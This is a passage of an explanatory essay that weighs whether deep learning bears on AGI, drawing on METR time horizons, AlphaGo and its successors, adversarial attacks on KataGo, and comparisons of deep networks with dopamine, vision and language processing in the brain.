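METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) puts this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its tasks are too short.

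The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a 16-hour horizon does not necessarily work for 16 hours. It is also defined by a 50% chance of success, and an employer would usually want much better odds.

A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, or 16 hours doubled seven times. According to METR's January figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. At those rates, it would reach a year of work in about 1.7 or 3.8 years. Critics reject the assumption behind this calculation that a year-long project differs from a two-day task only in length. In a year, a person learns the habits of colleagues, discovers which early decisions were mistakes and may become an expert in something that nobody knew at the start. If Byrnes's argument about frozen weights is right, the trend will break where success depends on this sort of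 learning.

The ARC-AGI-3 results bear on part of his argument. Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games with its weights fixed, and did much better when the software preserved its reasoning. Stored text seems to be an adequate substitute for changing the weights when the learning only has to last for one game. But the Standard harness keeps notes for only one game, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can build up knowledge over many games, where later discoveries depend on earlier ones.

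No benchmark comes close to the length of a project that takes several years. Laboratories would replace most models before a test that long was finished. Byrnes's example of an AI that builds a billion-dollar business on its own would be a fair test. Until someone has results from a similar test, critics can point to this gap but cannot show that it is permanent.

### What higher scores can establish

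Benchmark gains are evidence against the views of people who predicted they would not happen, such as anyone who thought in 2025 that language models would stay near 3% on ARC-AGI-2 because they only repeat what they have read. The strongest evidence comes from tests that critics chose in advance and companies could not practise for. ARC-AGI-3 met the first condition fairly well, but perhaps met the second less well after its release.

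The scores can also disprove specific claims that present methods are insufficient for AGI. For example, it is no longer reasonable to say that no language model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. But to show that present methods are sufficient, a test would have to cover everything in the definition of AGI, including the long projects that nobody has tested. The ARC Prize Foundation describes its tests as measures of the remaining gap between AI and AGI, and has made a harder version each time the scores rose.

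None of these tests identifies the algorithm a model uses. ARC-AGI-3 records a model's moves, and two programs that make the same moves get the same score even if they compute them differently. Similarly, a program can multiply two numbers by long multiplication or by looking up the product in a table, and its answers will be the same. Small programs that are not language models can also solve some of the earlier ARC tasks. Astra's written rules and shorthand are a clue to how it works, but researchers would have to examine the network's internal activity to find out which procedures produced them. Even then, researchers would not know whether an AGI had to use the same procedures.

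The exception would be a system that passed tests of every ability in the definition. Such a system would be an AGI, so the procedures it ran would be AGI algorithms, even if nobody could yet describe them.

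## Experiments on AlphaGo and its successors

AlphaGo's procedures are easier to identify than a language model's. DeepMind's engineers wrote its search by hand, published the whole method, and measured how well the program played when they removed parts of it.

### How AlphaGo chooses a move

A Go player has about 250 legal moves at a typical turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer could check every possible game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo uses two neural networks to reduce the number it has to check. The policy network narrows the choice of moves at each turn, and the value network lets the program avoid following every line of play to the end.

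After learning from 30 million positions in games played on an internet server, the policy network could predict an expert's move in a new position 57% of the time. The network then improved through reinforcement learning by playing against earlier versions of itself. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it won 85% of games against Pachi, a program of good amateur strength that runs 100,000 simulations per move.

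The value network was harder to train. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by only one stone but have the same winner. Its average squared error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a separate game that the improved policy network had played against itself, and the difference almost disappeared.

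During a match, AlphaGo's search repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the most promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
2. The policy network gives each legal move there a probability, P.
3. The value network estimates who will win. The program also plays the game out to the end with a fast, crude policy, and averages the two results.
4. For every move on the path, it adds one to the number of visits, N, and updates Q, the average result of all the visits so far.

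In the first step, the most promising move is the one with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where the total covers all the moves available in that position and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy network likes but the search has seldom tried. Suppose c = 1, Q runs from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and the search has made 100 visits to three moves:

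| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A has the best average, but the search visits B next because it has visited B less often. If this visit finds a strong reply by the opponent and returns −0.75, B's average falls to 0.20 and its sum to 0.34, so the search goes back to A. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, which here is A.

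The version that averaged both kinds of evaluation won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one. The search also worked better with the policy network trained only to imitate people than with the stronger one trained further by playing itself. Silver and colleagues think this is because people consider a wider range of good moves.

### What the successors removed and added

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games by starting from random moves and playing only against itself. A single network both suggests moves and evaluates positions, and the program no longer uses a crude policy to play games out to the end.

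AlphaGo Zero learns from its own search. In each position, the network gives probabilities p for the next move and an estimate v of the result. The search then produces its own probabilities, π, from the number of visits to each move, and these usually favour much stronger moves than p does. After the game, gradient descent reduces

L = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

where z is the actual result (1 or −1) and the sum covers all moves a. (The full formula also has a small penalty for large weights.) The network therefore learns to propose at once the moves that the search found only after some work. The next search starts from these better proposals and finds better moves still.

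After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained an identical network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within a day of starting to train, so imitating experts well and playing well are different skills, at least in Go.

AlphaZero, presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). It trains a new network for each game. In chess, it examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional program. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a game program can be both "general *and* strong", though "general" here means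 able to play three board games.

AlphaZero's search still uses the rules of the game to work out which position each move leads to. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns a substitute for the rules. It turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and learns to predict how each action changes that state and what reward will follow. The hidden state doesn't have to describe the board, as long as it leads to accurate predictions of moves, values and rewards. MuZero remained superhuman at the three board games and set a new record on a collection of Atari video games. Its search worked without the exact rules, which Hassabis had said made games easy, but the games themselves still had fixed rules.

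DreamerV3, the program in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), uses its learned model to look ahead only during training. The model learns to predict what will happen in the program's surroundings, then generates sequences of events that train both the actor, which chooses actions, and the critic, which estimates their value. When DreamerV3 acts, it uses the actor directly, without a tree search. It learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. To mine a diamond, a player must first gather wood and make a series of better tools.

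*TransDreamerV3* (2025) points out that DreamerV3 managed this only occasionally, and suggests that poor long-term memory may be the reason. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned a model of Minecraft from recordings of people playing and practised only inside that model. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Dreamer 4 completed each stage up to making a stone pickaxe in over 90% of attempts, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. DreamerV3 also learns a separate model for each domain, and its developers left a single model of many domains to future work.

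AlphaProof, described in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), applies AlphaZero's approach to mathematics. It works in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The position is an unfinished proof, a move is the next step, and the program wins when Lean accepts the whole proof. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, turned about a million problems into about 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to practise on.

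AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. A geometry program solved a fourth, and Google DeepMind (2024) equated the combined result with a silver medal. Human contestants have nine hours, but Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) reports that AlphaProof took several days of computation.

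### The network alone and with search

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search by having it play the move to which it assigned the highest probability. They rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Programs that searched had five seconds per move.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
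| AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Search adds 2,130 points to the Elo rating of AlphaGo Zero's network. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though the formula may not be accurate for such large differences. Without search, AlphaGo Zero would also be far weaker than the program that beat Lee Sedol.

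Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was nearly as strong as the program that beat Fan Hui, which ran its search on 176 graphics processors. The network should win about 37% of games between them, based on their ratings. Earlier programs that searched without deep networks had reached only amateur strength. DeepMind also compared four networks that were trained on the same games and used the same search. A newer network design added over 600 rating points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

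We can't divide AlphaGo Zero's strength cleanly between its network and its search. The network became strong by learning to match the search, which was itself strong because the network guided it. Changing only the network gained 1,200 points, which is evidence against crediting the hand-written search alone. The division hardly matters for the weak version of the claim, because the search is also one of AlphaGo's procedures. An AGI that searched in this way would share something with AlphaGo even if it had no deep network. The division matters more for the middle version, which is only about the networks.

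### Weak programs that beat superhuman ones

KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) trained an attacker program solely to beat it. The attacker could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position but had no access to its weights. KataGo did not learn during the games.

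The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end the game while behind under a technical scoring rule. A simple fix stopped this attack. A second attacker, trained with about 14% of the computation used for KataGo, found a much more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

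This attacker won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search. It won 97.3% when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. But the attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its games and used it unaided to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

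KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. The old attacker then lost all 50 games in one test, but after more training it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence further and tried two others:

| Defence | Win rate of one new attacker at 512 visits | Win rate of one new attacker at 65,536 visits |
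|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions chosen by hand | 91% | 56% |
| Nine rounds in which attacker and defender train in turn | 81% | 42% |
| A Transformer in place of the convolutional network | Not comparable | 78% |

Different attackers produced the two figures in each of the first two rows, and the first row also covers two versions of KataGo. The attacker that won 91% of its games used a new trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. Most of the others used new variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues found that the two defences based on extra training worked well against the attacks included in that training, but none of the three defences held up against newly trained attackers.

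KataGo seems never to have learned how to tell whether a ring-shaped group is safe, which amateurs learn easily. Its developer had suggested that a convolutional network judges groups by a local rule that fails on large ones. But the Transformer had the same weakness, so convolution can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because playing only against an opponent with the same habits is unlikely to expose the mistakes both sides share. They don't rule out a fault in deep learning generally.

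A person who lost to the ring trick twice would probably look out for it in the third game, but KataGo couldn't learn from its losses because its weights were frozen. This fits Byrnes's view that an AGI must keep learning. But in the failed defences, KataGo trained on many ring positions and still lost to new variations, so further training doesn't guarantee that a network learns the lesson a person would. The attackers were also deep networks, trained with a modified version of AlphaZero's method, so the same kind of learning that left the gap in KataGo's play could find it when the opponent changed.

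### The case for calling AlphaGo irrelevant

AlphaGo learned under conditions that few real tasks have. The rules never changed, every game ended with a clear winner, and the program could play as often as its computers allowed. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Someone starting a company can't try it a million times, and may wait years to find out whether an early decision was wise.

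The successors relaxed some of these conditions. MuZero and DreamerV3 didn't need the rules in advance, but they did need a reward and a lot of practice. AlphaProof could practise on millions of new problems because Lean can always determine whether a proof is valid. Its developers acknowledge that it is limited on other kinds of difficult problem (Nature Asia, 2025). Nobody has an equally reliable way to check business plans or scientific theories. A learned model can replace some real practice, but if the model is wrong, the program will learn to succeed in the model rather than in the real world.

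These facts are strong evidence that AlphaGo's algorithm is insufficient for AGI. They would show that it was irrelevant only if its procedures failed under any other conditions. That is possible, since a method that learns values from millions of results might be useless with only a few, and an AGI might need a quite different way of judging its options. The ring attack could be a sign of this, because it shows how badly a learned value can fail in positions that practice didn't cover. But KataGo's value estimates are good enough to guide superhuman play in ordinary games, so the failure is in how far they generalise. An AGI would need to generalise much better, and might do so with an improved form of the same learning.

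### What critics of language models expect an AGI to share with AlphaGo

Several people who doubt that language models lead to AGI expect AGI to use methods found in AlphaGo and its successors. AlphaGo Zero learns from the consequences of its own actions, which Sutton thinks language models fail to do. MuZero plans with a learned model of the general kind LeCun wants, though its model predicts only what matters for choosing moves.

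Byrnes makes the connection most explicitly. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he argues that the human brain runs a version of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet, with rewards such as the relief of hunger and penalties such as pain. *Intro to brain like AGI safety series just finished* adds that an AGI built this way would differ from every known algorithm. He still expects it to have much in common with actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning in the respects that matter for safety, except that its value estimates would have several components instead of one number. He sees hardly any such overlap with language models.

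A sceptic can object that the overlap exists only when the algorithms are described very generally. Any agent that pursues distant goals has to predict the results of its actions and compare them, so we should expect both AlphaGo and an AGI to do so. Byrnes himself doubts that people plan by anything like Monte Carlo tree search. In his example, someone fitting a book into a nearly full bag thinks of a way for the book to end up inside without tearing the bag, then fills in the details, rather than working through a tree of possible hand movements.

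The objection counts against expecting an AGI to use the formula with Q, P and N. But AlphaGo Zero's way of learning is more specific than "predict and compare". It trains one network both to estimate long-term results from experience and to imitate the conclusions of its own planning. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, also looked ahead and compared positions, but its programmers wrote the evaluation rules themselves. If an AGI learns its values from experience, as Byrnes and Sutton expect, it will share a procedure with AlphaGo that Deep Blue lacks. Nobody has built an AGI yet, though, and both men could be wrong.

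### Separate verdicts on GPT-3 and AlphaGo

GPT-3 and AlphaGo were both trained by gradient descent, but they learned different things in different ways. GPT-3 learned about thousands of subjects by predicting text, with no reward and no built-in search. AlphaGo learned about one game, largely from winning and losing, and it plans. The main arguments against one therefore don't apply to the other, such as LeCun's formula for compounding errors in the case of GPT-3, or the complaint that AlphaGo was given the exact rules of Go.

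People can reasonably disagree about whether AlphaGo or GPT-3 is closer to an AGI. Someone who agrees with Byrnes will choose AlphaGo, because it plans and learns values. Someone who thinks breadth is the hardest thing to achieve will choose GPT-3, because AlphaGo can only play Go. Neither answer supports the weak version in its shared-algorithm sense, which requires that an AGI share nothing with either system.

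Suppose a critic is 80% sure that an AGI would share no procedure with GPT-3, but only 40% sure that it would share none with AlphaGo. Even if they were certain about GPT-3, they could be at most 40% sure of the weak version. With 80% confidence about GPT-3, the figure is 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%, if the two judgements are independent. To be confident of the weak version, the critic would need a separate case against learned values, learned models and planning, which the best-known criticisms of GPT-3 don't provide.

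## Comparisons between deep networks and brains

Byrnes and Sutton expect an AGI to learn values from experience, but we have no AGI to check. The closest substitute is the human brain, the only system we know to have general intelligence. If a deep network and the brain run some of the same procedures, that would be direct evidence against the middle version in its shared-algorithm sense, because a general intelligence would be using part of what deep learning uses. Researchers have looked for shared procedures in how animals learn from reward, how they see, how people understand language, and how the connections between neurons change.

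### Dopamine and the temporal-difference error

The best-supported match began in psychology. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and experimenters then add a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. The food comes as no surprise, so there is nothing left to learn. In the early 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto built this idea into an algorithm called temporal-difference (TD) learning. The learner keeps a prediction, V(t), of the total reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. At each moment it computes an error:

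δ(t) = r(t) + γ · V(t+1) − V(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The learner changes V(t) by a fraction of the error. It doesn't have to wait for the final outcome, because it uses the next prediction in place of the rewards that have not arrived yet.

Suppose a light comes on and a drop of juice, worth 1, follows a few steps later. Let γ be 1 and let each error change the prediction by half the error. On the first trial every prediction is 0, so the juice produces an error of 1, and the prediction for that step rises to 0.5. On the second trial it rises to 0.75. On that trial the prediction also jumps from 0 to 0.5 one step before the juice, which produces an error of 0.5 and raises the prediction for that earlier step to 0.25. Over many trials the prediction spreads back to the light, but no further, because the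 animal can't tell when the light will come on.

| | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| After training | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| After training, but no juice comes | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared this pattern with recordings from single neurons in monkeys. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical that affects learning and motivation in many parts of the brain. A monkey received fruit juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual at exactly the moment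 the juice would have come. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons showed each of these responses.

The recordings showed a resemblance, but not how the brain would compute the error. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (Campbell, Ra and colleagues, 2025) looked for the mechanism in mice by using light to switch on a group of neurons in the striatum, a region that receives dopamine and seems to hold predictions of reward. The mice had no training, so they had nothing to predict. Even so, the activity of their dopamine neurons rose when the stimulation began and dipped when it stopped. Across seven patterns of stimulation, this activity followed the TD error that a prediction of the same shape would produce. The circuit therefore seems to do the subtraction automatically. A second experiment paired a smell with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres instead of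 a natural reward. The expected burst and dip gradually appeared, but they were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water.

Campbell and colleagues also estimated the discount factor γ from the circuit, at about 0.53 per second. At that rate, a reward ten seconds away is worth less than 0.2% as much as an immediate one. An earlier experiment gave a similar figure and another gave about 0.9. Even 0.9 is too low for an animal to value something years ahead, so people who plan careers must be using something in addition to this circuit.

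Deep networks follow this procedure to different degrees. AlphaGo Zero also learns from a prediction error, but computes it only after the game ends. The deep Q-network, and MuZero when it plays Atari games, use later predictions in place of the final result, as the TD formula does.

A defender of the middle version could answer that TD learning is older than deep learning and doesn't need it. The model that Schultz and colleagues matched to the monkey data only adds up a few weights. This is a fair defence of the middle version, but not of the strong one, which also covers TD learning.

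### A prediction from deep reinforcement learning

Standard TD learning predicts the average reward. In 2017 researchers at DeepMind improved their game-playing networks by training them to predict the probability of each possible reward. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, asked whether the brain also does this.

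One way to do it is to keep many predictions and adjust each one differently after good and bad surprises. Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A prediction that adjusts equally to both kinds of surprise settles at 5. One that adjusts three times as strongly to good surprises settles at the value V where 3 × (10 − V) = V, which is 7.5. One that adjusts three times as strongly to bad surprises settles at 2.5. A reward of 5 is then worse than expected for the prediction of 7.5 and better than expected for the prediction of 2.5. If each dopamine neuron follows its own prediction, the same reward should make some neurons fire more and others fire less.

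Dabney and colleagues tested this on recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random. After a middling amount, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their usual rate and 10 fired significantly below it. Noise can't easily explain the difference, because the amount at which a neuron switched from one response to the other was similar in both halves of the data. The neurons that reacted more strongly to good surprises also tended to switch at larger amounts, as the theory requires. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) found the same relationship in single neurons of the primate cortex. Makino and Suhaimi's *Distributed representations of temporally accumulated reward prediction errors in the mouse cortex* (2025) found neurons that track errors added up over time, as their reinforcement-learning models had predicted.

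The distributional result counts against the middle version in its evidential sense. Engineers adopted an idea because it improved deep networks, and that idea then led neuroscientists to a pattern in the brain that the older theory had given them no reason to look for. This would be a strange coincidence if deep learning had no connection with how brains learn.

### Recent challenges to the dopamine account

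In TD learning, the modeller chooses the learning rate, which is the fraction of each error added to the prediction. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that in mice the learning rate depends on the time between rewards. Thirsty mice heard a short tone and then received sugar water, with 60 seconds between trials for one group and 600 seconds for the other. In about an hour of training a day, the first group got 50 pairings and the second got 6.

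The mice with the long waits started licking at the tone after 8.8 trials on average, and the other mice after 94. Both groups had therefore trained for about an hour and a half, and getting a tenth as many rewards in that time had not slowed the long-wait mice's learning. Their dopamine response to the tone also appeared after a tenth as many trials. Burke and colleagues found the same proportion with waits of 30 and 300 seconds, and a similar rule when mice learned to expect a shock.

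They prefer a retrospective theory, in which a reward makes the animal look back for what came before it. TD learning would fit the results if its learning rate rose in proportion to the time between rewards, but TD learning doesn't imply that it should. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) also reports that whether dopamine climbs steadily as a reward approaches depends on the time between trials, which TD learning doesn't clearly predict.

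Qian and colleagues found that surprise rewards weaken a learned association more than rewards signalled by a different cue do, which seems to favour forward-looking prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that an animal may treat two cues for the same reward as alike. The second cue would then protect the first cue's association with the reward, even in an animal that learns by looking back.

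Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) review the debate in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* and call the basic finding one of the most replicated in neuroscience. They also list results that simple TD learning can't explain. Some dopamine neurons show nothing like a reward error, some respond when one reward replaces another of equal value, and dopamine helps animals learn associations that involve no reward. They expect the field either to greatly improve the TD theory or to abandon it.

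The effect on the claim that deep learning is irrelevant depends on which theory replaces the current account of dopamine. One proposal is that dopamine signals errors in predicting many features of the world as well as its value. That would still resemble deep learning, because DreamerV3 also learns by predicting what will happen next in its surroundings. If the retrospective theory is correct instead, the best-known example of a procedure shared by brains and deep networks will mostly no longer hold.

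### Networks that predict activity in the visual system

Other comparisons concern what a trained network computes. In 2014 the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins and colleagues recorded from the visual systems of two macaque monkeys as they looked at 5,760 images of 64 objects. They showed the same images to a layered network, which they had chosen for its ability to name objects, without using any brain data. For each recording site, they fitted a weighted sum of the network's outputs to the site's responses to some of the images, then tested it on the rest.

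The network's top layer accounted for about 48% of the explainable variance in the inferior temporal cortex, the last area in the chain that recognises objects. Explainable variance leaves out the variation in a neuron's responses to repeated showings of the same image. A lower layer best matched V4, an earlier area in the chain. Across many candidate networks, those that named objects better also predicted the neurons' responses better. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a network to design unnatural images that activated chosen V4 neurons more strongly than any natural image they had tested. A network that only happened to correlate with the neurons would probably have failed at this.

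The resemblance has limits. Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks trained on photographs rely heavily on texture. Shown the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, they tend to answer "elephant", while people answer "cat". In 2025 Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf compared more than 600 networks and found that as networks grew, their object recognition kept getting closer to human behaviour, but their match with neural activity levelled off. Scale alone therefore seems insufficient to make vision networks work more like the brain internally.

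### Language models and brain recordings

Schrimpf and colleagues applied the same method to language in 2021. They tested how well 43 language models could predict brain recordings from people reading sentences or listening to stories. Models that were better at predicting the next word generally matched the recordings better, and on two of the three sets of recordings the best models accounted for about 100% of the explainable variance.

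This does not mean that the models predicted everything in the recordings. Brain scans are noisy, so the researchers estimated a ceiling from how well other people's brain activity predicts that of a new person reading the same text. The score is

score = (correlation between model and brain) / (ceiling)

On one of the datasets where the best model scored about 100%, the ceiling was a correlation of about 0.32, which accounts for roughly 10% of the variation in the signal. The model predicted the signal about as well as other people's brains would, but most of what the scanner recorded remained unexplained. Some of that may be real brain activity that differs between people.

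In 2022 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded from electrodes in the brains of nine epilepsy patients who listened to a half-hour podcast. They reported that brain activity carried information about a word before the speaker said it and reflected surprise afterwards, and that GPT-2's context-dependent representation of a word predicted the activity better than a fixed one did. They argued that people and language models both continually predict the next word.

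Part of these results has a simpler explanation. In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-analysed the three sets of recordings from the 2021 study. Earlier researchers had split the data at random, so neighbouring moments from the same passage ended up in both the fitting and test data. With this split, because brain signals change slowly, a model that contained only information about which moments were close together, and no language, predicted them better than the language models did. When Feghhi and colleagues kept passages whole, sentence length and position accounted for everything that an untrained model had predicted in one widely used set. Those two features, together with fixed word meanings, accounted for most of what trained GPT-2 had predicted.

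Goldstein's evidence for prediction has a similar weakness. In 2025 Inés Schönmann and colleagues pointed out that neighbouring words in natural speech are related, so the current word carries information about the next one. They found the same apparent prediction in the sound of the speech, even though sound cannot predict anything. People probably do anticipate words, since they can guess many of them when asked, but this signal doesn't show that they do.

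Some of the match between language models and the brain holds up. Goldstein and colleagues reported in 2025 that the successive layers of a language model correspond to successive moments of activity in the brain's language areas. In the same year, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues followed models of eight sizes through training. They found that the match rose early, as the models learned grammar, then levelled off while the models kept gaining knowledge and reasoning ability. If this finding is right, language models resemble the part of the brain that handles the form of language. The abilities that matter most for AGI depend mostly on other parts of the brain, and the match gives little information about those.

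### Why a match does not identify the learning algorithm

Edges, objects and word meanings are useful to any system that has to deal with the world, so different ways of learning may all arrive at them, just as two surveyors with different instruments can draw the same map of the same land.

If networks made by different methods match the brain equally well, we can't infer from the match which method the brain uses. This has happened in research on vision. Yamins and colleagues found their 2014 network mainly by an automated search through possible designs, while later networks that fit the brain equally well got their weights by gradient descent. In 2021, Chengxu Zhuang and colleagues found that networks trained on unlabeled images matched the visual system about as well as networks trained to name objects. Colin Conwell and colleagues compared 224 networks in 2024 and found that convolutional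 networks and Transformers, which process images quite differently, predicted the human visual cortex almost equally well.

The fitting step weakens the inference further. Researchers fit a separate weighted sum of hundreds or thousands of network outputs to each recording site. The network can therefore predict the recordings if it contains the right information in some easily recovered form, even if it doesn't compute that information in the same order or by the same steps as the brain.

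These studies therefore bear more on the evidential sense of the claim than on shared algorithms. They show that gradient descent can find internal representations somewhat like a brain's. This removes one possible reason to think deep learning is irrelevant, namely that whatever it learns must be very different from how general intelligence represents the world.

### Does the brain use anything like backpropagation?

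A more direct test is to ask how the connections between neurons change. Deep networks find the gradient by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output and gives each unit its share of the blame. For unit i,

eᵢ = f′(aᵢ) · Σ wᵢⱼ · eⱼ

The sum covers the units j that unit i sends signals to. Here wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from i to j, eⱼ is the error already computed for unit j, and f′(aᵢ) is how much a small change in the input to unit i changes its output. Each weight changes in proportion to the error of the unit it leads to and the activity of the unit it comes from.

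A brain is unlikely to implement backpropagation exactly. A connection between neurons carries signals one way, so the error would have to return by a different connection, and there is no obvious way for that connection to have the same weight, wᵢⱼ. The returning errors would also have to be precise, take either sign, and leave the neurons' ordinary activity unchanged, whereas feedback in the cortex does change it. To learn about sequences by the standard method, backpropagation through time, a brain would also have to store every past state and run through them in reverse.

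Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that the first problem matters less than researchers had thought. They sent errors back through fixed random weights instead of copies of the forward weights. The forward weights gradually adjusted until the random feedback became useful, and the network learned to recognize handwritten digits about as well as with backpropagation. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov, Lillicrap and others tested this and related methods on a large collection of photographs, and the methods did much worse than backpropagation. A year later, Mohamed Akrout, Lillicrap and colleagues nearly closed the gap with a method in which the feedback connections learn to copy the forward ones from the neurons' activity.

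Richards has worked on how the brain might keep errors separate from ordinary signals. The main neurons of the cortex have two sets of branches, one near the cell body and one further away. In a 2017 model by Jordan Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards, the near branches receive sensory input and the far ones receive feedback, so a single neuron can compare the two. In a later model by Richards and others, neurons send the teaching signal as rapid bursts of firing.

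Experimenters have begun to check such ideas in mice. In a study first posted in 2023, Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues let mice control a display with a few chosen neurons, some of which moved it towards the goal and some away from it. Signals in the neurons' far branches differed between the two groups. Backpropagation similarly needs an error specific to each neuron, which a single reward signal broadcast to the whole brain would not provide. In 2025 William Wright, Takaki Komiyama and colleagues found that connections on the near and far branches of the same neuron change by different rules as a mouse learns a movement. This fits the two-compartment models, though it doesn't show that these changes approximate a gradient.

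In 2024 Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues proposed one rival theory, prospective configuration. Backpropagation changes the weights, and new activity follows. In prospective configuration, the network first settles into the activity it should have produced, and then the weights change to make that activity easier to reach next time. In their example, a bear that sees a river expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day its ear is injured and it hears nothing. Backpropagation would weaken the connections that both expectations share, so the bear would also expect less of a smell. Under prospective configuration, other connections compensate and the expected smell stays the same. Song and colleagues argue that their theory describes several experiments on human and animal learning better than backpropagation does.

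If the cortex approximates backpropagation, the middle version is false of the only general intelligence we know. If it uses prospective configuration, the answer depends on what counts as deep learning, because Song's networks also have several layers and adjust their weights along a gradient, but the gradient is of a quantity other than the output error. The sceptic's case requires the cortex to use a method less like deep learning than either of these, which present evidence doesn't rule out.

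### How much data a child needs

Language models learn from far more words than any person reads or hears. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition for models trained on small amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. The other figures here convert tokens to words at a rate of three words for every four tokens.

| Learner | Words | Multiple of the child's total |
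|---|---|---|
| Child, to age 13 | 100 million | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 225 billion | 2,250 |
| Meta's Llama 3 (2024) | about 11 trillion | about 110,000 |

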